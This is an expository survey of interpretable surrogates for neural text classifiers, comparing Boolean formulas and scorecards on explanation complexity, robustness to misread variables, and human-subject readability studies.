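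The smallest change that flips the decision may still be impossible in practice. A loan applicant can't become younger, and someone writing a message can't switch J-Miner's variables on and off separately. When Gao and colleagues deleted "dark" and "shameless" from a toxic comment, the variable "hate" and three others turned off, and the scorecard's total fell from 4.24 to −1.31. Changing only one line of the trace would have given a different result.

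### Why formulas are harder

If an AND group holds, it fixes a DNF's verdict, but some of its literals may be unnecessary. Audemard and colleagues' 14-literal DNF for recognising hollyhocks includes the group

x1 AND x2 AND x3 AND x4

A plant with all four features satisfies this group, so the trace names all four. But x1 and x2 are enough, because if either of the other features were missing, another group would hold instead. In the scorecard for the same classifier, x1 and x2 have weights of 3 and 2 and the threshold is 5, so a reader can see immediately that these two features are enough.

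A sufficient reason may also be missing from the formula altogether. Consider the filter that flags attached programs from known senders and links from strangers:

(known sender AND program) OR (NOT known sender AND link)

Suppose an email from a known sender has both a program and a link. The first group holds, so the formula flags the email. If the sender had been a stranger, the second group would have flagged it. "Program AND link" is therefore a sufficient reason to flag the email, whoever sent it, although it isn't a group in the formula. Removing the program is the smallest change that would flip the result.

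To drop a fact from a reason, an algorithm must check that the verdict stays the same on every input that shares the remaining facts. With a scorecard, it only needs to check the worst case, where every other variable takes its least favourable value. A Boolean formula may have no single worst case, because the least favourable value of one variable can depend on the others. In the filter above, a known sender counts against a flag when there is a link and no program, but a stranger counts against it when there is a program and no link.

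In a DNF, this problem affects only flagged emails, even though they have the short traces. Reasons for delivery are easier to trim because a set of facts guarantees delivery if it rules out every group, and each group can be checked separately. The smallest flip for a delivered email is also easy to find, since it completes the group with the fewest failed literals.

### What the complexity results cover

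Audemard and colleagues treat readability as a matter of which questions a computer can answer efficiently. They consider nine, of which three concern a single input:

- finding a sufficient reason
- listing the smallest flips
- listing the smallest sets of present features that would keep the verdict if the other features were absent

The other six concern the classifier as a whole:

- counting the inputs in a class
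- listing those inputs
- checking whether a class requires or forbids some combination of features
- checking whether a feature is irrelevant to a class
- checking whether a feature only ever counts in one direction
- measuring how far a typical example is from the most distant member of its class

All nine are tractable for decision trees, meaning that the computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of the tree's size. For the listing tasks, this limit applies to the wait between answers. None of the nine is tractable for DNFs or decision lists unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. Trees are easier because every input follows exactly one path, so a program can handle each path separately, whereas an input can match several groups of a DNF at once.

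Audemard and colleagues don't include scorecards in their comparison, but the other results give a partial answer. In the next table, "fast" means tractable.

| Question about one input | Scorecard | Decision tree | DNF or decision list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a sufficient reason | fast | fast | NP-hard |
| Find the smallest sufficient reason | fast | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Find a smallest flip | fast | fast | NP-hard |

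The middle row comes from Barceló and colleagues, who show that trees lose their advantage when the reason has to be the smallest possible. For formulas in general, Amgoud and Cooper (2026) show in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* that checking whether a proposed change alters the verdict takes time proportional to the number of variables, while finding the smallest such change is NP-hard.

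Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024) prove in *Local vs. Global Interpretability* that even for a single weighted sum, such as a scorecard, it is hard to check whether knowing a particular set of variables always settles the verdict, whatever values those variables take. The difficulty comes from weights that can be very large numbers. A scorecard with 16 variables worth −5 to 5 points each can produce at most 81 different totals, so a program can check them all.

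The hardness results matter even less for a five-literal formula. Its variables have at most 32 combinations of values, so a program can answer every question in the table by trying them all. The same approach works for 16 variables. The results start to matter for a long DNF over many variables, such as the 130 yes-or-no features in the census data mentioned earlier.

Finding the fewest changes that flip a J-Miner formula doesn't require a full search, because each variable appears only once, so changing one part can't affect another. A true AND becomes false if any part does, so it is enough to flip the part that needs the fewest changes. A false AND becomes true only if all of its false parts do. For an OR, flipping the false part that needs the fewest changes is enough to make it true, but making it false requires flipping all of its true parts.

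### DNFs with short reasons

Longer DNFs can also be manageable if their structure is restricted. Cooper and colleagues study classifiers in which every verdict, whether flag or deliver, has a sufficient reason of at most k facts. They prove that at most 2k^k different reasons (54 for k = 3) are then enough to explain every verdict, however many variables there are. For a small fixed k, a program could prepare the list once and look up a reason for each new case, though they don't present this as a result about computing time.

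"Three out of five" has this property with k = 3, because any three present cues guarantee a flag and any three absent cues guarantee delivery. A decision tree for it must be five questions deep. Scorecards don't always have short reasons. For "at least 8 of 16", a reason for a flag takes eight facts and a reason for a delivery takes nine, though both are easy to find.

Cooper and colleagues also propose a form called a nested k-DNF, which always has the property. To build one, write k rows of k literals. Each AND group takes literals from the start of one or more rows, up to k in total. Any DNF with at most k groups of at most k literals fits this pattern, including

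(link AND money) OR (attachment AND request)

for which k is 2. A decision tree for this formula needs to be four questions deep.

On 11 public data sets, nested DNFs trained on true labels were about as accurate overall as decision trees with the same k, but results varied by data set. With k = 6, the DNFs scored 79.6% on diabetes and the trees 77.4%, while on a tic-tac-toe data set the DNFs scored 77.6% and the trees 92.3%. A decision tree at most k questions deep also gives a reason of at most k facts for every verdict, so the limit on reason length doesn't explain the gap on tic-tac-toe. The gap may come partly from the simple program that fitted the DNFs, since Cooper and colleagues suggest that a more sophisticated one could do significantly better. They didn't test how closely nested DNFs can match a neural network.

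### When a program misreads a variable

All of these answers assume that the variables are correct. J-Miner reads its variables from the network's hidden states, so using its scorecard on a new message requires running the network too. If another program predicts the variables from the text instead, it will get some of them wrong.

For a scorecard, each wrong variable moves the total by the size of that variable's weight. The change is adverse if it moves the total towards the threshold and favourable if it moves it away. Adding up the changes of each kind gives

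new margin = old margin + favourable changes − adverse changes

where a negative result means that the total has crossed the threshold. Favourable changes can never be less than zero, so the verdict is certain to hold if

adverse changes < old margin

Gao and colleagues prove this condition for any scorecard. It depends on the weights of the misread variables rather than their number. The original spam scorecard, which flags at 3 points, illustrates it.

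| Email | Total | Margin | Misread variables | Adverse | Favourable | New total | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known sender, no link, no money | −3 | 6 | sender and link | 5 | 0 | 2 | still deliver |
| Stranger, link, money | 4 | 1 | money | 2 | 0 | 2 | changes to deliver |
| Known sender, link, money | 1 | 2 | sender and money | 3 | 2 | 2 | still deliver |

The first email satisfies the condition, and no two misread variables could change its verdict. The third fails it because the adverse changes exceed the margin, but a favourable mistake happens to offset them, so an email can fail the condition without its verdict changing.

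The equivalent formula, link AND money AND NOT known sender, would make the same mistakes because it gives the same verdict on every combination of values. A single misread literal makes a true conjunction false, but it can't make a conjunction true if two of its literals are false. If changing the verdict takes at least m changes, the verdict stays the same when up to m − 1 variables are misread. For the *Twilight* tweet, the formula can turn positive only if both "bad" and "worse" are switched off, so no single mistake can change its verdict.

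Long conjunctions are especially fragile. Suppose all five cues are on and a program misreads each one 10% of the time, independently. An AND of all five then comes out true only 59% of the time, because every cue must be read correctly. A rule that requires at least three of the five gives the right verdict 99% of the time, because it can tolerate two mistakes. The same AND written as a scorecard, with one point for each cue and a threshold of 5, would be just as fragile. Scorecards are safer only when many inputs score more points than the threshold requires.

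### J-Miner's text reader

To run the scorecards without the original network, Gao and colleagues trained a much smaller text model (33 million weights), which they call a reader, to predict the 16 variables from each message. They kept the scorecards' weights fixed. Averaged over the six two-class tasks, the reader got 3.7 of the 16 variables wrong per message and got all 16 right on only 18.4% of messages.

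The scorecards still kept 88.2% of their original verdicts. The margin condition guaranteed 83.9%, and in the other 4.3% the reader's mistakes happened not to change the verdict. Surprisingly, the scorecards agreed with the network more often using the reader's variables (91.1%) than using the correct ones (88.8%). The reader's mistakes removed a disagreement with the network on 7.0% of messages and created one on 4.8%.

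The mistakes helped because, when they changed the total, they moved it towards the network's verdict 86.1% of the time. In the *Twilight* tweet, the reader missed "amazing" and switched on seven negative variables that had been off, taking the total from −2.255 to −8.782. At least half of the variables were wrong, yet the verdict was the same and the margin was nearly four times as large. That margin would badly mislead anyone using it to judge how close the original decision was.

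Gao and colleagues also trained a second version of the reader with an extra output that learned to match the network's probability for each class. They removed this output after training, so the scorecard still produced the final verdict. The next table compares the two versions. F1 measures how well a reader recovers the variables, combining the share of its predicted activations that are correct with the share of real activations that it finds. A perfect score is 1.

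| Task | Fidelity, correct variables | Fidelity, first reader | Fidelity, second reader | F1, first reader | F1, second reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam messages | 98.3% | 97.3% | 98.7% | 0.919 | 0.914 |
| Tweet sentiment | 84.3% | 90.2% | 92.0% | 0.571 | 0.564 |
| Formality | 95.3% | 92.3% | 95.5% | 0.738 | 0.696 |
| Film reviews | 89.5% | 92.7% | 94.2% | 0.738 | 0.721 |
| Toxicity | 90.5% | 89.0% | 89.8% | 0.682 | 0.672 |
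| Sarcasm | 75.0% | 84.8% | 89.3% | 0.466 | 0.363 |
| Mean | 88.8% | 91.1% | 93.3% | 0.686 | 0.655 |

The second reader matched the network more often on every task but recovered the variables less well. Both of its outputs used the same internal representation of the text, so training it to predict the verdict probably biased it towards variables that usually go with that verdict. Its mistakes moved the total towards the network's verdict 91.0% of the time. The first reader learned only from the variables, but the network's verdicts still had some influence on it because Gao and colleagues chose which trained version to keep by its agreement with the network.

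A third model of the same size, trained to predict the network's verdict without variables or a scorecard, reached 92.8%. It did not differ significantly from the second reader on any task. The second reader could therefore owe most of its fidelity to learning to classify the text itself and then choosing variables that produce the right total.

This weakens the trace as an explanation of the network. The trace still shows exactly how the scorecard's points add up to its verdict, but the variables the scorecard received may not have been active in the network. On sarcasm, the second reader raised fidelity by 14.3 percentage points, yet only 72.7% of the scorecard's verdicts matched those it gave with the correct variables. An auditor of the original network should therefore take the trace from the network's own hidden states, even though the reader's version agrees with the network more often.

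Gao and colleagues report no matching test of their Boolean formulas. A five-literal formula uses at most five of the 16 variables. If the first reader's mistakes were spread evenly across the variables, a formula that used five would have about 1.2 of them wrong on average. How many verdicts this would change depends on how often a single literal decides the outcome. The test would need no further training, because the readers already predict every variable that the formulas use.

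## Testing whether people can read and use each form

A trace can be complete and correct and still be useless to someone who loses count halfway down. Whether people can follow a surrogate has to be settled by experiment, and researchers have used the word "readable" for several different things:

- how short the model is, in literals, rules or variables
- how quickly and accurately a person can run it by hand
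- how well a person can predict its verdict on a new or altered input
- whether a person notices when it is wrong and corrects for it
- how much people like it

Length is the only one that a program can calculate without asking anyone, so it's the one that fitting methods usually limit.

### Why length is only a stand-in

Two formulas with five literals each can take different amounts of effort to evaluate. For A AND B AND C AND D AND E, a person checks the literals in order and stops at the first false one. For (A AND B) OR (C AND (D OR E)), they also have to keep track of the brackets and know which false literals settle the result.

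No fixed conversion between literals and weights measures a reader's effort correctly for every decision. With the spam rule link AND money AND NOT known sender, a person checks 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 = 1.75 literals on average before knowing the result, if each literal is equally likely to hold or fail, independently of the others. With the equivalent scorecard, they look up all three facts, add the points and compare the total with the threshold, unless they notice early that the remaining lines can't change the result. But for "at least three out of five", the scorecard only requires counting to three, while the DNF has 30 literals.

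In *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) measured which kinds of complexity slow people down. Participants recruited through a crowdsourcing site saw sets of if-then rules about the foods an alien likes or the medicines it needs. Because the aliens were fictional, participants couldn't answer from prior knowledge. They made recommendations that fitted the rules, checked whether given recommendations fitted, and judged whether changing one fact about the alien would change the answer.

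The researchers recruited 900 people but analysed only 367, mainly because many failed the practice questions. The table gives their estimates of how much time each change to the rules added to a correct answer.

| Change to the rules | Food | Medicine |
|---|---|---|
| One more rule | 1.0 s | 1.2 s |
| One more term in the rules' outputs | 1.6 s | 2.4 s |
| One more repetition of a relevant fact | 0.9 s | 1.9 s |
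| One more intermediate concept | 5.9 s | 6.0 s |
| Defining concepts separately by name instead of writing them out in the rules | 7.9 s | 13.0 s |

Going from one intermediate concept to five therefore added about 24 seconds, while going from two rules to ten added 8 or 9 seconds. The effect of repetition was too small to distinguish from chance. None of these changes clearly affected accuracy, which Lage and colleagues attribute to telling participants to put accuracy before speed. Questions about a changed fact were the hardest. People took 9 to 21 seconds longer on them than on questions that asked for a recommendation, and got them wrong more often.

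These results cast doubt on two ways of keeping formulas readable. J-Miner allows each variable only once, which rules out "if A then B, otherwise C". If repeating a fact slows readers by a second or two, that restriction loses fidelity for little gain in readability. But A might be harder to follow than the repeats in the experiment, because it must be true in one half of the formula and false in the other.

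Naming a repeated part, such as "looks like an invoice", can also shorten a formula. Lage and colleagues found that such names hindered people, though they had expected them to help. They suggest testing whether names work better when the concept is familiar, as an invoice would be, or when the rules use it more often.

Whether the rules are ordered also matters. Lage and colleagues chose unordered rules partly because people in an earlier experiment had described them faster and more accurately than rule lists. In that experiment, 47 students on a data-mining course worked with one form or the other for diagnosing diseases. When they described in writing which patients the model would assign to a disease, 81% of the descriptions based on unordered rules were correct, against 17% of those based on a rule list. The gap was smaller on true-or-false questions, where students averaged 97% correct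 and 28 seconds with unordered rules, against 82% and 36 seconds with a rule list.

Students with the rule list often forgot that a rule applies only after all the earlier ones have failed. That mistake does more harm when students describe a whole class than when they trace one case from the top. The two models also came from different learning programs, so order wasn't the only difference.

### Running trees and weighted sums by hand

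Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, had 1,000 people recruited online run three kinds of model by hand: a decision tree, a logistic regression and a very small neural network. The inputs were two to five numbers with no meaning attached. The researchers made the data simple enough for every kind of model to classify perfectly, which avoids a common problem in such comparisons, where one form is easier to read only because it is less accurate.

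Each participant worked out a model's output for one input. The researchers then changed one number in the input and asked for the new output. Participants could see the earlier calculations but had no space to redo them. The results cover the 930 people who passed a simple addition check and said they had really tried.

| Task | Tree | Logistic regression | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the model | 77.1% correct | 63.7% | 59.8% |
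| Predict the verdict after a change | 77.3% | 62.3% | 53.7% |
| Both | 63.9% | 45.7% | 36.2% |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy on either task alone. If everyone either worked out the answer or guessed, 54% of people worked it out for the tree and 27% for the regression. People took longest over the neural networks, sometimes more than half an hour. The researchers didn't ask how confident people were in each answer.

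The regression was harder to apply than a scorecard would be. People had to multiply numbers such as −218 by decimals such as 0.2, add the results, and convert the total into a probability, although the sign of the total was enough to determine the verdict. A scorecard that gives whole-number points for yes-or-no facts needs no multiplication, so people using one would probably score higher than the 63.7% in the table. The tree is also an imperfect substitute for a Boolean formula, because a DNF has no single path to follow. The experiment is good evidence that people apply small trees more reliably than regressions with decimal weights, but much weaker evidence about formulas and scorecards.

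Slack and colleagues also tried to replace length with a better measure of effort, the number of operations a computer performs to reach the verdict. In their example tree, a verdict after five questions takes 17 operations and one after ten questions takes 32. People became less accurate as this number rose for trees, but there was no clear trend for regressions or networks, possibly because their counts covered a narrow range. The measure also counts looking up a number and multiplying two decimals as one operation each, though most people would find the multiplication harder.

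*An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule* (Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues, 2011) compared ways of laying out a model. Lumadjeng and colleagues cite it as showing that a model's format and complexity can affect people's accuracy, response time and confidence.

Rules and weights also differ when they explain a single prediction. In another experiment, 26 students with some training in machine learning saw either a short rule whose conditions nearly always led to the same classifier verdict or a list of at most five weighted features. They then predicted the classifier's verdicts on ten new cases, with instructions to choose "I don't know" unless they were very confident.

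On income data, after one explanation, students with a rule answered 43% of the cases, all correctly, and took 13 seconds per case. Students with weights answered 89% of the cases at 29 seconds each, and 68% of their answers were right, so they got about 61% of all cases right and 28% wrong. After a second explanation, 90% of the answers from students with weights were right, compared with 87% from students with rules.

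Of the 26 students, 21 preferred the rules. They seem right if a confident wrong answer is harmful, but the weights let them answer more cases. Part of this difference comes from the task, because a rule for one prediction doesn't apply to most other inputs. A Boolean surrogate for the whole network classifies every input, so nobody would have to judge whether it applied.

### Predicting a weighted sum and catching its mistakes

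People who can add up a scorecard may still fail to notice when its prediction is badly wrong. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, studied this in four experiments in which 3,800 participants used weighted sums that predict apartment prices. Some participants had a model with two features (bathrooms and floor area) and others had one with eight. Half of each group could see the weights. The predictions were the same in nearly every case, so any difference in behaviour came from the presentation.

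In the first experiment, each person practiced on ten apartments. For each new apartment, they then guessed what the model would predict, saw its actual prediction, and gave their own estimate of the price. People who could see the two weights guessed the model's predictions most accurately, and those who could see all eight were the least accurate, behind even people who saw no weights.

This is a warning about J-Miner's sixteen-weight scorecards, but not a direct test of them, because the apartment models multiply weights by measurements and produce prices in dollars, which is harder than adding up points. Someone willing to write the sum down could probably manage sixteen lines, but would be unlikely to do so for every message in an audit.

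Seeing a simple model's weights made little difference to how people used it. Participants shown a model with two visible weights rated their confidence in its predictions 0.25 points higher, on a five-point scale, than those shown a model with eight hidden weights, but their own estimates of apartment prices were no closer to the model's. When Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues repeated the experiment with prices closer to those in the rest of the United States, the difference in confidence was no longer significant. In both experiments, people would have been more accurate on average for ordinary apartments if they had accepted the model's prediction.

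The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, whatever the number of bedrooms, so its prediction for an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms was far too high. The most surprising result was that participants who could see the weights stayed closer to this prediction than those who couldn't, even though the weights showed why it was too high.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the weights gave people so much to look at that they didn't notice the apartment was unusual. Two later experiments support this. When people saw an on-screen notice that the apartment was unusual, the difference almost disappeared. When people estimated every price themselves before seeing the model, those with visible weights corrected its mistakes better than in the first two experiments.

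An auditor could copy both measures by judging each message before looking at the trace and having a program flag unusual combinations of variables. These experiments included only weighted sums, so they don't show whether a Boolean formula would distract people less.

### What finance professionals and AI researchers preferred

Lumadjeng and colleagues asked 36 people about simplified versions of their equations for loan default and online shopping fraud. For each data set, respondents saw the pruned equation, the directional rule, the scorecard and the tally, with no information about how well each one predicted. They rated each form from 1 to 5 for how easy it was to understand and chose the one they would use in practice. They also answered questions about how a particular condition would affect the prediction.

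Between 92% and 100% of the answers to those questions were correct for every form, including the equation. The equation's lower ease ratings, mentioned earlier, therefore don't reflect a failure of basic understanding. The two professional groups disagreed about which they would use:

| Preferred form | Finance and risk professionals | AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Directional rule | 57% | 18% |
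| Scorecard or tally | 29% | 72% |
| Pruned equation | 14% | 10% |

The finance group had 14 members, three of whom also did AI research, and the other group had 20. The comparison leaves out two respondents with neither background. Each person chose once for each data set, so the 57% is 16 of 28 choices. Lumadjeng and colleagues call the assessment exploratory. The result is still interesting because finance already uses scorecards, and one might have expected people in the field to prefer them.

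This result is not evidence in favor of Boolean rules. The directional rule for fraud predicts fraud when many accounts share the internet address, many share the device, the sex indicator is 1 and the purchase value is low. The model adds the logarithms of the first three values and subtracts that of the fourth, so a very high value on one feature can make up for a low value on another. Most people would instead read the rule as requiring all four conditions. The comprehension questions covered only the effect of a stated condition, so someone who misread the rule this way could still have answered them correctly.

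The fraud scorecard, by contrast, can be turned into a genuine Boolean formula. It gives 5 points for a widely shared address, 2 for a widely shared device and 1 each for the other two conditions, and it flags a total of 8 or more out of 9. An email filter's designer would recognise the pattern:

shared address AND shared device AND (sex indicator OR low purchase value)

The formula has four literals and gives the same output as the scorecard on every input. Showing the scorecard to one group and the formula to another would compare the two notations with nothing else changed, but the respondents never saw a pair of equivalent forms.

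### A test at equal fidelity

Most of these experiments used models learned from data or rules that the researchers had written. Surrogates of networks are harder to test because a person can apply a surrogate perfectly and still be wrong about the network. In one study, 33 people answered questions about rule-based surrogates of a five-layer network for diagnosing depression. Between 84% and 95% of the answers were correct, depending on which program had produced the rules. The questions didn't test whether people understood the network, and none of the surrogates was a scorecard.

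A better test would ask people to predict the network's verdicts from a formula or from a scorecard with the same fidelity. Suitable material already exists. On the formality task, J-Miner's five-literal formula and its eight-variable scorecard each agreed with the network on 94.0% of new texts. Researchers would need to round the scorecard's weights to whole points and check that its fidelity was still about 94%. They could then proceed as follows:

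1. Assign people at random to the formula, the scorecard or no surrogate. Show everyone the same practice texts with the network's verdicts.
2. Give everyone the same new texts, along with the values of the variables. Ask for the network's verdict and a confidence rating, and record the time.
3. Change one variable and ask for the surrogate's new verdict, with no space to redo the calculation. Choose the changes so that half of them reverse the verdict, as Slack and colleagues did, so that always answering "no change" scores 50%.
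4. Repeat the second step with other texts but without the variables' values, so that people have to judge from the names alone whether each variable is on. This would measure the harm done by misleading names.

The test needs a group with no surrogate because the network misclassified only 31 of the 600 formality texts, so people who ignored the surrogate and judged whether a text was formal might match the network most of the time. Including as many of those 31 texts as possible would make this strategy less successful. Each surrogate should also disagree with the network on the same number of selected texts, because two surrogates with the same overall fidelity can differ in fidelity on a particular selection.

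The sample would have to be much larger than 36. A study would need about 680 answers for each form to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 85% and 90% correct at the usual 5% significance level. That assumes every answer comes from a different person. Collecting several answers from each person would reduce the number of people needed but increase the total number of answers needed, because one person's answers tend to resemble each other.

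The results could also show how much fidelity is worth giving up for a form that is easier to use. Let F be a surrogate's fidelity and s the share of inputs on which a person makes a slip and gets its verdict wrong. If slips are equally likely whether or not the surrogate matches the network, the person's predictions agree with a two-class network on a share of inputs equal to

F(1 − s) + (1 − F)s

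A person who uses a scorecard with 94% fidelity and makes mistakes on 10% of inputs would predict the network's output correctly 85.2% of the time. A person who uses a formula with only 90% fidelity but makes mistakes on 2% of inputs would be correct 88.4% of the time, and so would predict the network better with a less faithful surrogate.
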